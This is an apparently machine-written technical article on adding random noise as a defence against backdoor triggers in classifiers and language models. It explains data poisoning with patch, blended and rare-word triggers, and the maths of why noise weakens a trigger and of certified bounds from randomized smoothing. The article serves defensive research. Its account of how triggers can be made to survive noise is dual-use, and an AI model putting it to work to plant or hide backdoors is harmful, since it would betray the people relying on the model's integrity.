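# Random noise as a defence against backdoor triggers: how it works, what can be proved and where it fails

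## Backdoors, triggers and the places where noise can be added

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that stays hidden until the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The model works as expected on ordinary inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Researchers first demonstrated the attack on modern neural networks in 2017. In one family of the many defences proposed since then, the defender adds random noise to the training data, the inputs or the numbers inside the model. A model trained and run with such noise should depend less on any one small pattern, whichever one the attacker chose. Some versions of this defence are supported by a mathematical proof, and others only by experiments.

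### A red square on 500 photographs

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, built about the simplest backdoor possible. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, pasted a small red square onto a random 1% of the training images, and changed the labels of those images to class 0, aeroplane. The training set has 50,000 images, so 500 of them have the square. A frog with a red square, for example, is now labelled "aeroplane". A classifier trained on this set in the usual way learns the backdoor. The attacker can then add the square to a new photograph of a horse and expect the classifier to answer "aeroplane".

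The classifier picks up the square because nothing else in the picture of the frog supports the label "aeroplane". Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that the model comes to rely heavily on the trigger because only the trigger connects such mislabelled images to their label, and a fixed pattern is easy to learn.

Each of the 500 altered images is a poisoned example, and their share of the training set, 1%, is the poisoning rate. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that researchers most often test rates of 1% and 5%. The attacker in the running example changes the labels, but in "clean-label" attacks the poisoned images keep their correct labels. These attacks are harder for a human inspector to notice but usually need more poisoned examples.

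To measure the backdoor, an evaluator stamps the square onto test images. The attack success rate is the share of these images that the classifier labels as aeroplanes. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, leave out images that already belong to the target class, since labelling a real aeroplane correctly is not evidence of a backdoor. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images from the other classes, so if the classifier labelled 8,100 of them as aeroplanes, the attack success rate would be 90%. Even a classifier without a backdoor will score a little above zero, because it sometimes mistakes a bird for an aeroplane.

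Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the square that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker wants it high, because a customer who checks a model on held-out data will reject one that performs badly. The defender has to track it too, because noise can lower the attack success rate simply by ruining the classifier. In the 2025 survey, about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported attack success, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy.

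In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts the training set and later adds a trigger to inputs that the finished model receives. A single trigger works on almost any input. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and computes a small change to one input that fools a normally trained model. In other forms of data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training set but does not change the inputs that the finished model receives.

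### What a trigger can look like

The red square is a patch, which overwrites a few pixels and leaves the rest alone. Patch triggers go back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a classifier of US street signs trained to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it bore a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note.

An attacker can also spread the change thinly over the whole picture. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), the trigger is a second image, either a Hello Kitty drawing or a field of random pixels, blended into photographs of faces at a ratio of 0.2, so that every pixel keeps four fifths of its own value and takes one fifth from the pattern. Moderate noise leaves the pixels of a bright patch easy to distinguish. It may hide the change to each pixel in a blended pattern, but a classifier can add up these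 small changes because they all follow the same template. How visible a trigger is to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much noise would hide it from the model.

For images, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists triggers that vary with the input, and physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings that set off a backdoored face-recognition system.

In text, the simplest trigger is a rare word. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, gives the example of "tq", which makes a backdoored model label a passage containing it as negative. *GradSentry* (2026) mentions "cf" and "mn", and also describes triggers that don't depend on a particular word, such as a grammatical construction or a style of writing that runs through the whole sentence. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so noise for text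 has to misspell, drop or swap words, or alter the numbers the model uses to represent them.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Some triggers arise without anyone tampering with the data. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that adding deer antlers to a photograph can push a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 towards the answer "deer", and that a small tennis ball can do the same for "tennis ball" on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call these "natural trojans" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which sums up a multi-year programme of the US intelligence community's research agency. They give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. The term "backdoor-like" covers all cases where a feature that the model learned as a shortcut works as a trigger for whoever discovers it.

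A planted backdoor can have triggers that the attacker didn't plan. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) measured how the original trigger shifts a classifier's internal representation of an image, then searched for other changes to the image that produce a similar shift. They found patterns that look quite different from the original trigger but activate the same backdoor. Some still worked after a defence had suppressed the original. Low attack success with the known trigger is therefore weaker evidence that a model is clean than it appears.

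The data alone may not distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Every label is still correct, but a model trained on these pictures becomes more likely to label other things "cat" when a hat is present. They conclude that no method can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature without some assumption about the data or the attack, and that every defence relies on such an assumption, whether stated or not.

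Defending with noise relies roughly on the assumption that the trigger is more fragile than the features that identify the true class. This is plausible if the trigger is a small red square, but much less so if it is a hat. The defender doesn't need to find the trigger or decide whether anybody put it there. However, noise can also erase faint features that are genuine, and many of the features a classifier needs for good accuracy occur in only a few training examples.

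### Six places for the noise

The defender can add noise at any stage between the dataset and the answer. The most direct method is to add a small random number to every pixel of every training image, including the red squares. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) trains the classifier on blends of several images with Laplace noise added. Most other work uses Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The defender can also randomise the labels. If any label might be wrong by chance, a modest number of deliberately wrong ones should have less influence on the classifier.

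Noise can be added to test inputs after training, just before the model gives its answer. In text, it can be limited to certain words. The method in *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) first identifies the words with the most suspicious influence on the prediction, then inserts or replaces one or two characters in them at random positions, so that a trigger word may no longer match what the model learned.

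The other three places are inside the model. Embeddings are the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words before processing them. Unlike words, they can take noise of any size. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, which training adjusts. Gradients are the corrections that training computes from each batch of examples and applies to the weights. Differentially private training, which was designed to keep individual records confidential, usually caps the influence of each example on a correction and then adds noise to the total. Goldblum and colleagues note that it also gives some resistance to poisoning, because a small number of altered examples can have only a limited effect on the model.

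Some defences in this literature use optimised perturbations instead of random noise. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BEEAR, which searches for the change in embedding space that best brings out the harmful behaviour and then trains the model to behave safely despite it. BAN, one of the defences that Abad, Franch and colleagues tested, also optimises its perturbations, but applies them to a network's neurons. Such methods may work well, but the proofs for random noise don't apply to them, because those proofs depend on knowing the probability distribution that the noise was drawn from, and an optimised perturbation isn't drawn from one.

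### What the defender controls

The defender's position determines which of these places they can use. Someone who trains a model on suspect data, such as images scraped from the web, has the most freedom. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, this defender cannot tell which ones, but can add noise to all 50,000 and train as many models as the budget allows.

Someone who fine-tunes a model that another party trained starts after the backdoor is already in place. Reese and colleagues explain that the TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get theirs from vendors or public repositories, with little or no view of the training data. There may have been no poisoned data at all, since an attacker with access to the model can alter its weights directly. The defender can add noise to the weights, or to a fresh set of trusted images during fine-tuning, but not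 to the red squares in the original training images, so the noise has to undo an association that the weights already hold. Fine-tuning alone is an unreliable remedy. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, and the trigger still did harm. Goldblum and colleagues report that a basic backdoor almost disappears when the new owner retrains every layer, though attackers have since designed triggers to survive later training.

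A user who can only query a model, typically through a company's online interface, is in the weakest position. This user sees neither the data nor the weights and can change only the input. Li and colleagues proposed flipping or shrinking each image before classification for this case, since doing so requires no clean examples and no access to the model's internals. Random noise can be added to the input for the same purpose.

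| Where the noise goes | Training on suspect data | Fine-tuning a received model | Querying only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | yes | new data only | no |
| Labels | yes | new data only | no |
| Test inputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Embeddings | yes | yes | rarely |
| Weights | yes | yes | no |
| Gradients | yes | during fine-tuning only | no |

### One noisy model or a vote of many

The same noise added to the same images can give different kinds of protection, depending on how the defender uses it. In noise augmentation, the program draws new noise each time training passes over the 50,000 photographs, so the frog with the red square looks slightly different on every pass. Training produces one classifier, which gives one answer per photograph and takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. In general, no theorem limits what a trigger can do to this classifier, and the case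 for augmentation rests on experiments. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) reported experimental evidence for data augmentation more broadly. *DP-InstaHide* is a partial exception because its mixing and noise together satisfy a form of differential privacy, which provides a guarantee.

The second defender uses randomized smoothing, which replaces the single answer with a majority vote. The technique began as a defence against evasion attacks, where the defender classifies many noisy copies of one input and returns the most frequent answer. A backdoor attacker also changes the training set, so the vote has to include training. The defender draws noise once for the entire training set, trains a classifier on the result, and repeats this many times with new noise, training from scratch each time. All the classifiers then vote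 on a new photograph, which also has noise added. If the winning answer has a large enough majority, the defender can prove that no trigger below a certain size, called the certified radius, could have changed it.

The guarantee applies only to the vote of the whole collection of classifiers. A defender who uses one classifier alone, perhaps to save money, has a noisily trained model with no certificate. A user who can only query a model can still take a vote over noisy copies of the input, but the result applies only to that model, including any backdoor it contains. It can establish how far a photograph can change without changing the vote, but not how the vote would have gone if the training data had been clean.

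## Why noise in training weakens a learned trigger

A single model trained with noise usually has no guarantee against triggers, but simple mathematical models show why the noise should help and when it shouldn't. The central result comes from *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995), which showed that training with a small amount of input noise has nearly the same effect as penalising the model's sensitivity to its inputs. A backdoored classifier is very sensitive to its trigger, so the penalty works against the backdoor.

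### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Take a model with one output, f(x), that should match a target y, and measure its error by the squared difference (f(x) − y)². Now add an independent random amount, with mean zero and variance σ², to every number in the input. If the noise is small, the output changes by roughly the noise times the slope of f, plus a smaller correction for the curvature of f. Positive and negative amounts of noise are equally likely, so the terms that are linear in the noise cancel on average. This leaves:

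average error ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² × (sum of squared slopes) + σ² × (f(x) − y) × (sum of curvatures)

The slopes are the first derivatives of f with respect to each input number, and the curvatures are the second derivatives. Bishop showed that the last term hardly matters, because with plenty of data, a flexible model that minimises the error outputs close to the average target for each input, so f(x) − y averages almost zero. The model therefore minimises its ordinary error plus σ² times its squared slopes.

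In linear regression the output is a weighted sum of the input numbers, f(x) = w·x. The slopes are the weights and there is no curvature, so the penalty is exactly σ²‖w‖², the noise variance times the squared length of the weight vector, however large the noise is. Statisticians call linear regression with this penalty ridge regression.

Most classifiers use a different measure of error, cross-entropy, for which Bishop derived a similar penalty. This penalty divides each squared slope by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. When written in terms of the raw score that the model converts into p, it multiplies the score's squared slopes by p(1 − p) instead. The penalty for a steep score is therefore small when the classifier is already very confident.

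### A trigger in a linear model

Suppose an attacker adds a fixed pattern δ to a fraction q of the training examples, chosen at random, and raises the target of each by c. Suppose also that the clean data do not vary in the direction of δ, for example because the trigger sits in a corner that is black in every clean image. The length of the trigger, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

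Without noise, linear regression learns this trigger perfectly, and adding δ to a new input raises the output by c. To see what noise does, look only at the direction of δ. There the data take two values, 0 for clean examples and ‖δ‖ for poisoned ones, so their variance is ‖δ‖²q(1−q). Their covariance with the target is c‖δ‖q(1−q). The best weight in that direction is the covariance divided by the variance plus σ². Multiplying this weight by ‖δ‖ gives the trigger's effect on the output, which is c times

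‖δ‖²q(1−q) / (‖δ‖²q(1−q) + σ²)

This factor is the share of the trigger's effect that survives the noise. At a poisoning rate of 1% it comes to:

| Trigger | Length | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value changed by 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 100 pixel values changed by 1 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changed by 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.88 | 0.23 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first trigger turns a black dot white and the third is barely visible. At σ = 0.5, however, the third keeps almost six times as much of its effect as the first. The defender should therefore consider a trigger's overall length and how often it occurs, because the formula does not include visibility.

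The factor is one half when σ equals ‖δ‖√(q(1−q)), or roughly √q times the trigger's length. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as long to keep the same factor at the same noise level.

The factor differs from the attack success rate, which also depends on each input's clean output. If the two classes have targets −1 and +1 and the attacker flips −1 to +1, then c is 2. The trigger must keep more than half of its effect to push a clean output of −1 above zero, but only more than a tenth to do the same for a clean output of −0.2.

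### Quiet directions and longer triggers

Real images vary at least a little in most directions, and this variation acts like added noise. If the clean data have variance v in the direction of the trigger, and that variation is unrelated to the target, v is added to σ² in the denominator. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, found a formula of the same form for purely random data with variance 1. A trigger of length α on a share θ of the examples, with labels flipped from −1 to +1, shifts the average output by 2α²θ/(1 + α²θ) when the ridge penalty is negligible, where the 1 in the denominator is the variance of the data.

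An attacker therefore does best with a trigger that points in a direction in which the data hardly vary. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that among triggers of equal length, a linear model trained with squared loss learns most strongly the one that points in the direction of least variance. They saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves that if the data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length above zero in that direction can succeed. Adding noise removes this option because it gives the training data a variance of at least σ² in every direction.

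The attacker can still respond with a stronger trigger. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can backdoor regularised linear regression with high probability, if the attacker knows the details of training and can make the trigger strong enough. In the formula above, the surviving share also approaches 1 as the trigger gets stronger, whatever the noise level. Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how strong a trigger in an image can be. If the attacker changes every value by the full range in one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 20% of the effect survives at σ = 0.5.

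Often the attacker can use a long trigger in training but only a short one afterwards, since a sticker on a real stop sign, for example, has to stay small. Flynn and colleagues proved that in this case a longer training trigger helps only up to a point. Beyond that point, the model can fit the poisoned examples with a small weight, which gives the short trigger little effect. In the linear example, with 1% poisoning, σ = 0.5 and a trigger of length 1 at test time, the surviving effect peaks when the training trigger has a length of about 5, rising from 0.04 to 0.10.

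### Useful features shrink too

The formula is not specific to triggers. A genuine feature of length 1 that appears in 1% of images, such as an unusual marking on a rare kind of frog, also keeps only 4% of its effect at σ = 0.5. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found more generally that regularisation methods meant to suppress shortcuts sometimes also suppress the features that really determine the label.

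Noise can even make a model rely more on a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits were coloured red or green, and colour was a tempting but unreliable clue. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 increased the networks' reliance on colour. The linear formula suggests that this happens because colour affects every pixel of the digit and varies across the whole dataset, so it behaves like a long and very frequent trigger, while the differences in shape are fainter. The paper also proves, for a simplified model of the data, that a feature weaker than the noise leaves almost no trace in the data's main patterns of variation. But smaller training batches, which make each update to the weights noisier, reduced the reliance on colour in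 their experiments.

This is fairly strong evidence that input noise is not a general fix for shortcuts. Noise is more promising against backdoors, because triggers are usually rare.

Even for a rare trigger, a smaller weight does not guarantee a lower attack success rate. In Granziol and Flynn's model, a larger ridge penalty always reduces the weight on the trigger. Yet at realistic settings, with about 1% of examples poisoned, a larger penalty tended to make the attack more successful. Success in this model depends on how far the trigger shifts the model's output relative to the output's random spread, and the penalty reduces that spread too.

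### What changes in a neural network

A neural network is easier to backdoor than a linear model because it learns its features as well as how much weight to give each, while a linear model's features are fixed. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear classifier with one that has a single extra component, which squares its response to one learned direction. When that direction lines up with the trigger, the component detects the trigger, and its contribution grows with the fourth power of the trigger's length instead of the square, as in the linear model. With a hundredth of the poisoned examples, the attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as long, compared with 10 times in the linear case.

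Their tests used data simulated from the statistics of handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% of the time without it. A defender who sets the noise level from the linear example would therefore underestimate the attacker.

Seddik and Seddik's formulas allow for any amount of variation in the data, so they can include added noise, although the two did not study noise as a defence. Suppose the clean data have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the trigger's direction, and the defender adds noise with σ = 0.5 to both training and test inputs. If the noise hardly blurs the difference between the classes, the attacker then needs a trigger about five times as long, with or without the learned feature. With the learned feature, however, the trigger needed before noise is added is shorter.

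Features in a network can also compete with each other, unlike uncorrelated features in a linear regression. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in small two-layer networks, a shortcut that is as strongly correlated with the label as possible suppresses the learning of the genuine signal. The theorem does not directly apply to a trigger on 1% of examples, which is much more weakly correlated with the label over the whole dataset. But it does mean that one cannot work out the effect of noise on a network one feature at a time.

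A defender can also penalise sensitivity directly, without adding noise. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proved that such a penalty weakens the influence of poisoned examples but also reduces the model's capacity to fit its data. In one comparison, using a deep image classifier with 2% of examples poisoned, attack success after 90 passes over the training data was 7% with the strongest penalty and 82% with a tenth of that penalty. Clean accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. After 450 passes with the strong penalty, however, attack success had risen to 71%. Bishop's penalty applies to the slope of the output, but Granziol's applies to the slope of the error, so it fades on examples that the model already fits well. This may be why the backdoor returned.

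The linear example also simplifies the labels by assuming that the attack raises every poisoned example's target by the same amount. In the attack with the red square, a frog and a horse both become "aeroplane", so the change depends on the original class. Input noise doesn't correct these labels, so even if it hid every red square, the classifier would still be training on about 450 mislabelled images of animals and vehicles.

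### Large noise blurs the labels

Bishop's approximation holds only for small noise. For larger noise, it is easier to consider what an ideal classifier would learn. Its best answer at any point depends on which training examples the random noise could have moved there, so it learns a blurred version of the original labels.

In a simplified case, all frog photographs are identical, and 1% of the copies have the trigger and the label "aeroplane". Given a frog with the trigger, the ideal classifier should answer "aeroplane" only if the point is more likely to have come from the 1% with the trigger than from the 99% without it. For Gaussian noise this means 0.01 > 0.99 × exp(−‖δ‖²/2σ²), which holds when the trigger is longer than about 3σ. A trigger of length 1 would still work at σ = 0.1 but not at σ = 0.5. At a poisoning rate of 0.01% the threshold rises to about 4.3σ, so an attacker who poisons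 a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger only about 40% longer. For a very flexible classifier, the trigger's length therefore matters far more than how often it appears in the training data.

Blurring also affects clean accuracy. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) studied when training with noise is worthwhile for randomized smoothing of test inputs, a defence against evasion attacks. Practitioners normally train the classifier with noise because voting with an ordinary one gives poor accuracy. They proved that this training brings no benefit in general without stronger assumptions about the data. For some data distributions, any training noise within a certain range increases the vote's error on clean inputs. Their proof assumes two classes and a learner that finds the best possible classifier, and it doesn't cover triggers.

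Whether training noise helps depends on what the paper calls the interference distance, roughly the distance between separate regions of the same class. If the regions are far apart, training noise shrinks each one at its edges, and the vote shrinks it again. If they are close together, training noise can help. The paper's simplest example has two short intervals of class 1 with a narrow gap of class 0 between them and class 0 on both sides. The vote uses noise so wide that neither interval can get a majority, so the classifier outputs 0 everywhere. Training noise fills the gap, and the merged interval is wide enough to get a majority. The classifier is now wrong only inside the gap. If the gap is too wide for the training noise to fill, the benefit disappears.

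The gap in this example is a small region of one class surrounded by another, as is a cluster of poisoned frog images labelled "aeroplane". Noise can erase both, even though the gap may consist of genuine examples. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, Pal and Sulam found that some training noise always reduced the error of the vote, which suggests that real images of one class lie fairly close together. The best amount of training noise often differed from the amount used in the vote, although practitioners usually set the two equal.

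## The proof for Gaussian noise added to a training set

The models in the previous section show how noise weakens a trigger on average, for particular kinds of data and learners. Randomized smoothing gives a bound for each individual prediction without such assumptions, based only on the size of the majority in the vote. The proof starts with noise on a single test image and then extends to a whole training set.

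### A vote over noisy copies of one image

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier and smooth it by a vote over noisy copies of the image, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image shorter than

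R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the outcome of the vote. R is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 2.33 for 99%, with the same numbers but a minus sign for 20% and 1%.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier outputs "frog" on 99% of the noisy copies and "aeroplane" on the other 1%. The radius is then 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. An attacker who raises one pixel value from 0 to 1 makes a change of length 1, so the vote is still "frog". If the split were 80% to 20%, the radius would be only 0.42 and the same change might succeed.

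The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. Noise with σ = 0.5 on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 28, but it can certify a radius of only about 1, because the attacker chooses one direction while the noise spreads over all of them. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula for the radius, which matters when the noise covers 50,000 images instead of one.

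### Why a large majority survives a small shift

The proof compares two clouds of points. Noisy copies of the original image form a cloud centred on that image. If the attacker changes the image by δ, its noisy copies form a cloud of the same shape, shifted by δ. The defender knows what share of the original cloud the classifier labels "frog" and needs to know how low that share could be in the shifted cloud.

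Nobody can analyse a large neural network at every point in these clouds, so the proof considers the worst possible classifier instead. Of all the classifiers that output "frog" on a share p_A of the original cloud, this is the one that outputs "frog" on the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

At any point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original cloud is

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²)

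where x is the original image. This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore cuts the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It answers "frog" on the side away from the attacker's shift, where the ratio is low, and "aeroplane" on the other side. Any other classifier with the same p_A must move some of its "frog" answers across the boundary, to points where they count for more in the shifted cloud. Its "frog" share after the shift can therefore only be higher. This exchange argument comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart.

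The rest is arithmetic. For a share p_A of the original cloud to lie on the "frog" side, the boundary must be at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The shift moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the "frog" share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The winner cannot change as long as its lowest possible share is above the runner-up's highest, and solving this inequality for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius.

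Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight. For any longer change, the classifier with the flat boundaries has the same p_A and p_B, but its vote changes. Two earlier proofs by other groups gave smaller radii. If the original classifier is linear and has two classes, the certified radius equals the distance to its boundary.

### The whole training set as a single input

The proof does not require x to be an image or the classifier to be a neural network. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes smoothing as an operation on any function and any source of randomness, of which Cohen and colleagues' vote is one example. The paper uses smoothing to defend against attackers who change training labels.

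*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same freedom against backdoors. It treats a classifier as a function h(x, D) of the test image x and the training set D, computed by training a model on D and running it on x. The 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 contain about 154 million numbers, so the training set is a single point in a space with about 154 million dimensions. Adding a red square to 500 photographs moves that point. The defender moves it too, by adding random noise, and trains one model for the vote on each noisy version.

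The general theorem in *RAB* allows noise of any distribution on the training set, the test image or both. Its condition uses the language of statistical tests. Suppose someone sees one draw of the noise and must guess whether the attacker's changes have shifted it. A type I error is a guess of "shifted" when there was no shift, and a type II error is a guess of "not shifted" when there was one. Let β*(a) be the lowest type II error rate that any test can achieve while keeping its type I error rate at or below a. The vote cannot change if

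β*(1 − p_A) + β*(p_B) > 1

A classifier can serve as a test if we read "frog" as "not shifted" and every other answer as "shifted". The share of unshifted noise on which it gives another answer is at most 1 − p_A, so β*(1 − p_A) is the lowest share that "frog" can have after the shift. The highest share that the runner-up can reach is 1 − β*(p_B). The condition requires the lowest possible share for "frog" to exceed the highest possible share for the runner-up. Without an attack, it reduces to p_A > p_B.

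For Gaussian noise, the test is the one from Cohen and colleagues' proof in a much larger space, and the condition becomes

√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where δᵢ is the change to training image i. The left side is the total trigger norm, the length of the attacker's shift of the whole training set. The right side is the same as for a single image.

The defender has only the poisoned training set, so p_A and p_B have to come from models trained on it. Removing the triggers shifts the training set by the same distance as adding them, so the theorem can be applied from the poisoned set to the set without triggers. The theorem also allows the pattern to differ between images, which matters for a patch because the change it makes to each image depends on the pixels it covers.

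### How the bound shrinks with more poisoned examples

If the attacker adds one pattern δ to r examples, the total trigger norm is √r‖δ‖. The bound for the pattern itself is then

‖δ‖ < (σ/(2√r))(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5 and only two answers in the vote, the longest trigger that the defender can certify is:

| Share of models that give the winning answer | 1 poisoned example | 50 poisoned examples | 500 poisoned examples |
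|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 0.16 | 0.052 |

The red square is far outside these limits. Suppose it covers nine black pixels and raises their red values from 0 to 1, a change with norm 3. In 500 images the total trigger norm is about 67. Even if 99% of the models agreed, σ would have to be about 29. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so a classifier could not learn from images with that much noise.

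In the linear example in the previous section, noise with σ = 0.3 was enough to remove half the effect of the same trigger. That result depended on the poisoning rate, so 500 poisoned images among 5 million would have had much less effect than 500 among 50,000. The certificate depends only on the number of poisoned images, regardless of how many clean images are in the training set.

The gap arises because the certificate has to hold for every possible way of learning from the data. *RAB* includes a tightness theorem, like Cohen and colleagues', which proves that no larger bound is possible if only p_A and p_B are known about the vote. The proof constructs the worst learner, which subtracts the original training set from the noisy one, measures how much of the attacker's exact pattern remains across all the poisoned images, and bases its answer on the total. The clean images don't affect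 this total. By adding up faint evidence from 500 images, the learner can detect a trigger that the noise hides in each one separately.

Nobody would train such a classifier, and it would be useless on any other task. A real network may therefore resist much longer triggers than its certificate covers. Proving that it does would require assumptions about how the network learns, which the theorem is designed to avoid.

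### Uniform noise has a hard limit

Weber and colleagues also derived the bound for uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between two limits a and b. With this noise, the cloud is a box with sides of length b − a, which the attacker's changes move. The share of the box that still overlaps its old position is the product of 1 − |change|/(b − a) over every number the attacker changed in the poisoned images.

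In the worst case, the winner loses all the votes outside the overlap and the runner-up gains just as many. The winner therefore stays the same if the share outside the overlap is less than (p_A − p_B)/2.

The bound for uniform noise falls faster than the Gaussian one as the attacker poisons more images. For a vote of 99% to 1% and a trigger that changes one number in each of 500 images, uniform noise with a total width of 1 certifies a change of up to about 0.0013. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, about 0.29, certifies up to 0.030, more than 20 times as much. Weber and colleagues used Gaussian noise in their experiments because it gives the larger radius.

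If a single number changes by b − a or more, the boxes don't overlap, so the noisy data is enough to tell whether the trigger is there. *RAB* proves that no certificate is possible in that case, even if every model gives the same answer. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so two Gaussian distributions always overlap, and a large enough majority could in principle certify a trigger of any length.

### Training the models and counting their votes

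Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, because that would take infinitely many training runs. *RAB* estimates them from a finite number of models, N, in five steps:

1. Draw Gaussian noise for every training image and add it once. The noisy images then stay fixed.
2. Train a model on them.
3. Compute a hash of the finished model file, which is a string of digits that any change to the file would alter. Use it as the seed for one more noise pattern, and store that pattern with the model.
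4. Repeat the first three steps until there are N models.
5. To classify a new image, add each model's stored pattern to the image, run the model, and count the answers.

The defender uses the counts to calculate a cautious lower limit for p_A and upper limit for p_B, and puts them into the formula for the radius. If the radius is at least as large as the trigger that the defender wants to rule out, the procedure returns the winning answer with a certificate. Otherwise it abstains.

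Adding the stored noise pattern to a test image makes it resemble the training images. Each model was trained only on noisy images, so it often misclassifies clean ones. In *RAB*'s tests on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at small radii was about 20% without the pattern and about 80% with it.

Seeding the pattern with the hash means that the same model always adds the same pattern. Adding the pattern and then classifying is therefore one deterministic rule, and the theorem applies to it directly. The proof would also work with independent noise for each test image when the test image is the same in both cases, as in Weber and colleagues' Gaussian bound. They write that independent noise would weaken the bound, which would be true if the bound also had to cover a change to the test image.

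The number of models limits the radius that the vote can prove. If all n votes agree, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a lower limit for p_A of α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. Weber and colleagues set α to 0.001 and trained 1,000 models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette. The largest possible radius is therefore about 2.46σ with 1,000 models and 1.83σ with 200. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 4σ needs around 100,000 votes. With test-image noise, they could run one model 100,000 times, which took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but training noise would require training 100,000 models.

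A K-nearest-neighbour classifier avoids repeated training runs because it labels a new image by comparing it with all the training images and taking the most common label among the K closest. The noise is added to each training image independently, so one can calculate the probability that each image falls within any given range of distances from the new one. Weber and colleagues group the distances into a fixed number of ranges and combine these probabilities into exact values for p_A and p_B. This requires no sampling, so sampling error does not limit the radius. However, this kind of classifier is much less accurate than a neural network on ordinary photographs.

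### What the certificate covers

Suppose the vote labels a picture of a frog with a red square as "frog", and the certificate covers the total trigger norm of the attack. The certificate then shows that the same picture, red square included, would have received the same label if the training images had contained no red squares. The size of the square on the test picture doesn't matter, because the picture is identical in both cases.

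The bound also holds against an adaptive attacker who knows σ, the training code and every clean image and chooses the trigger accordingly, provided the attacker cannot predict the random noise.

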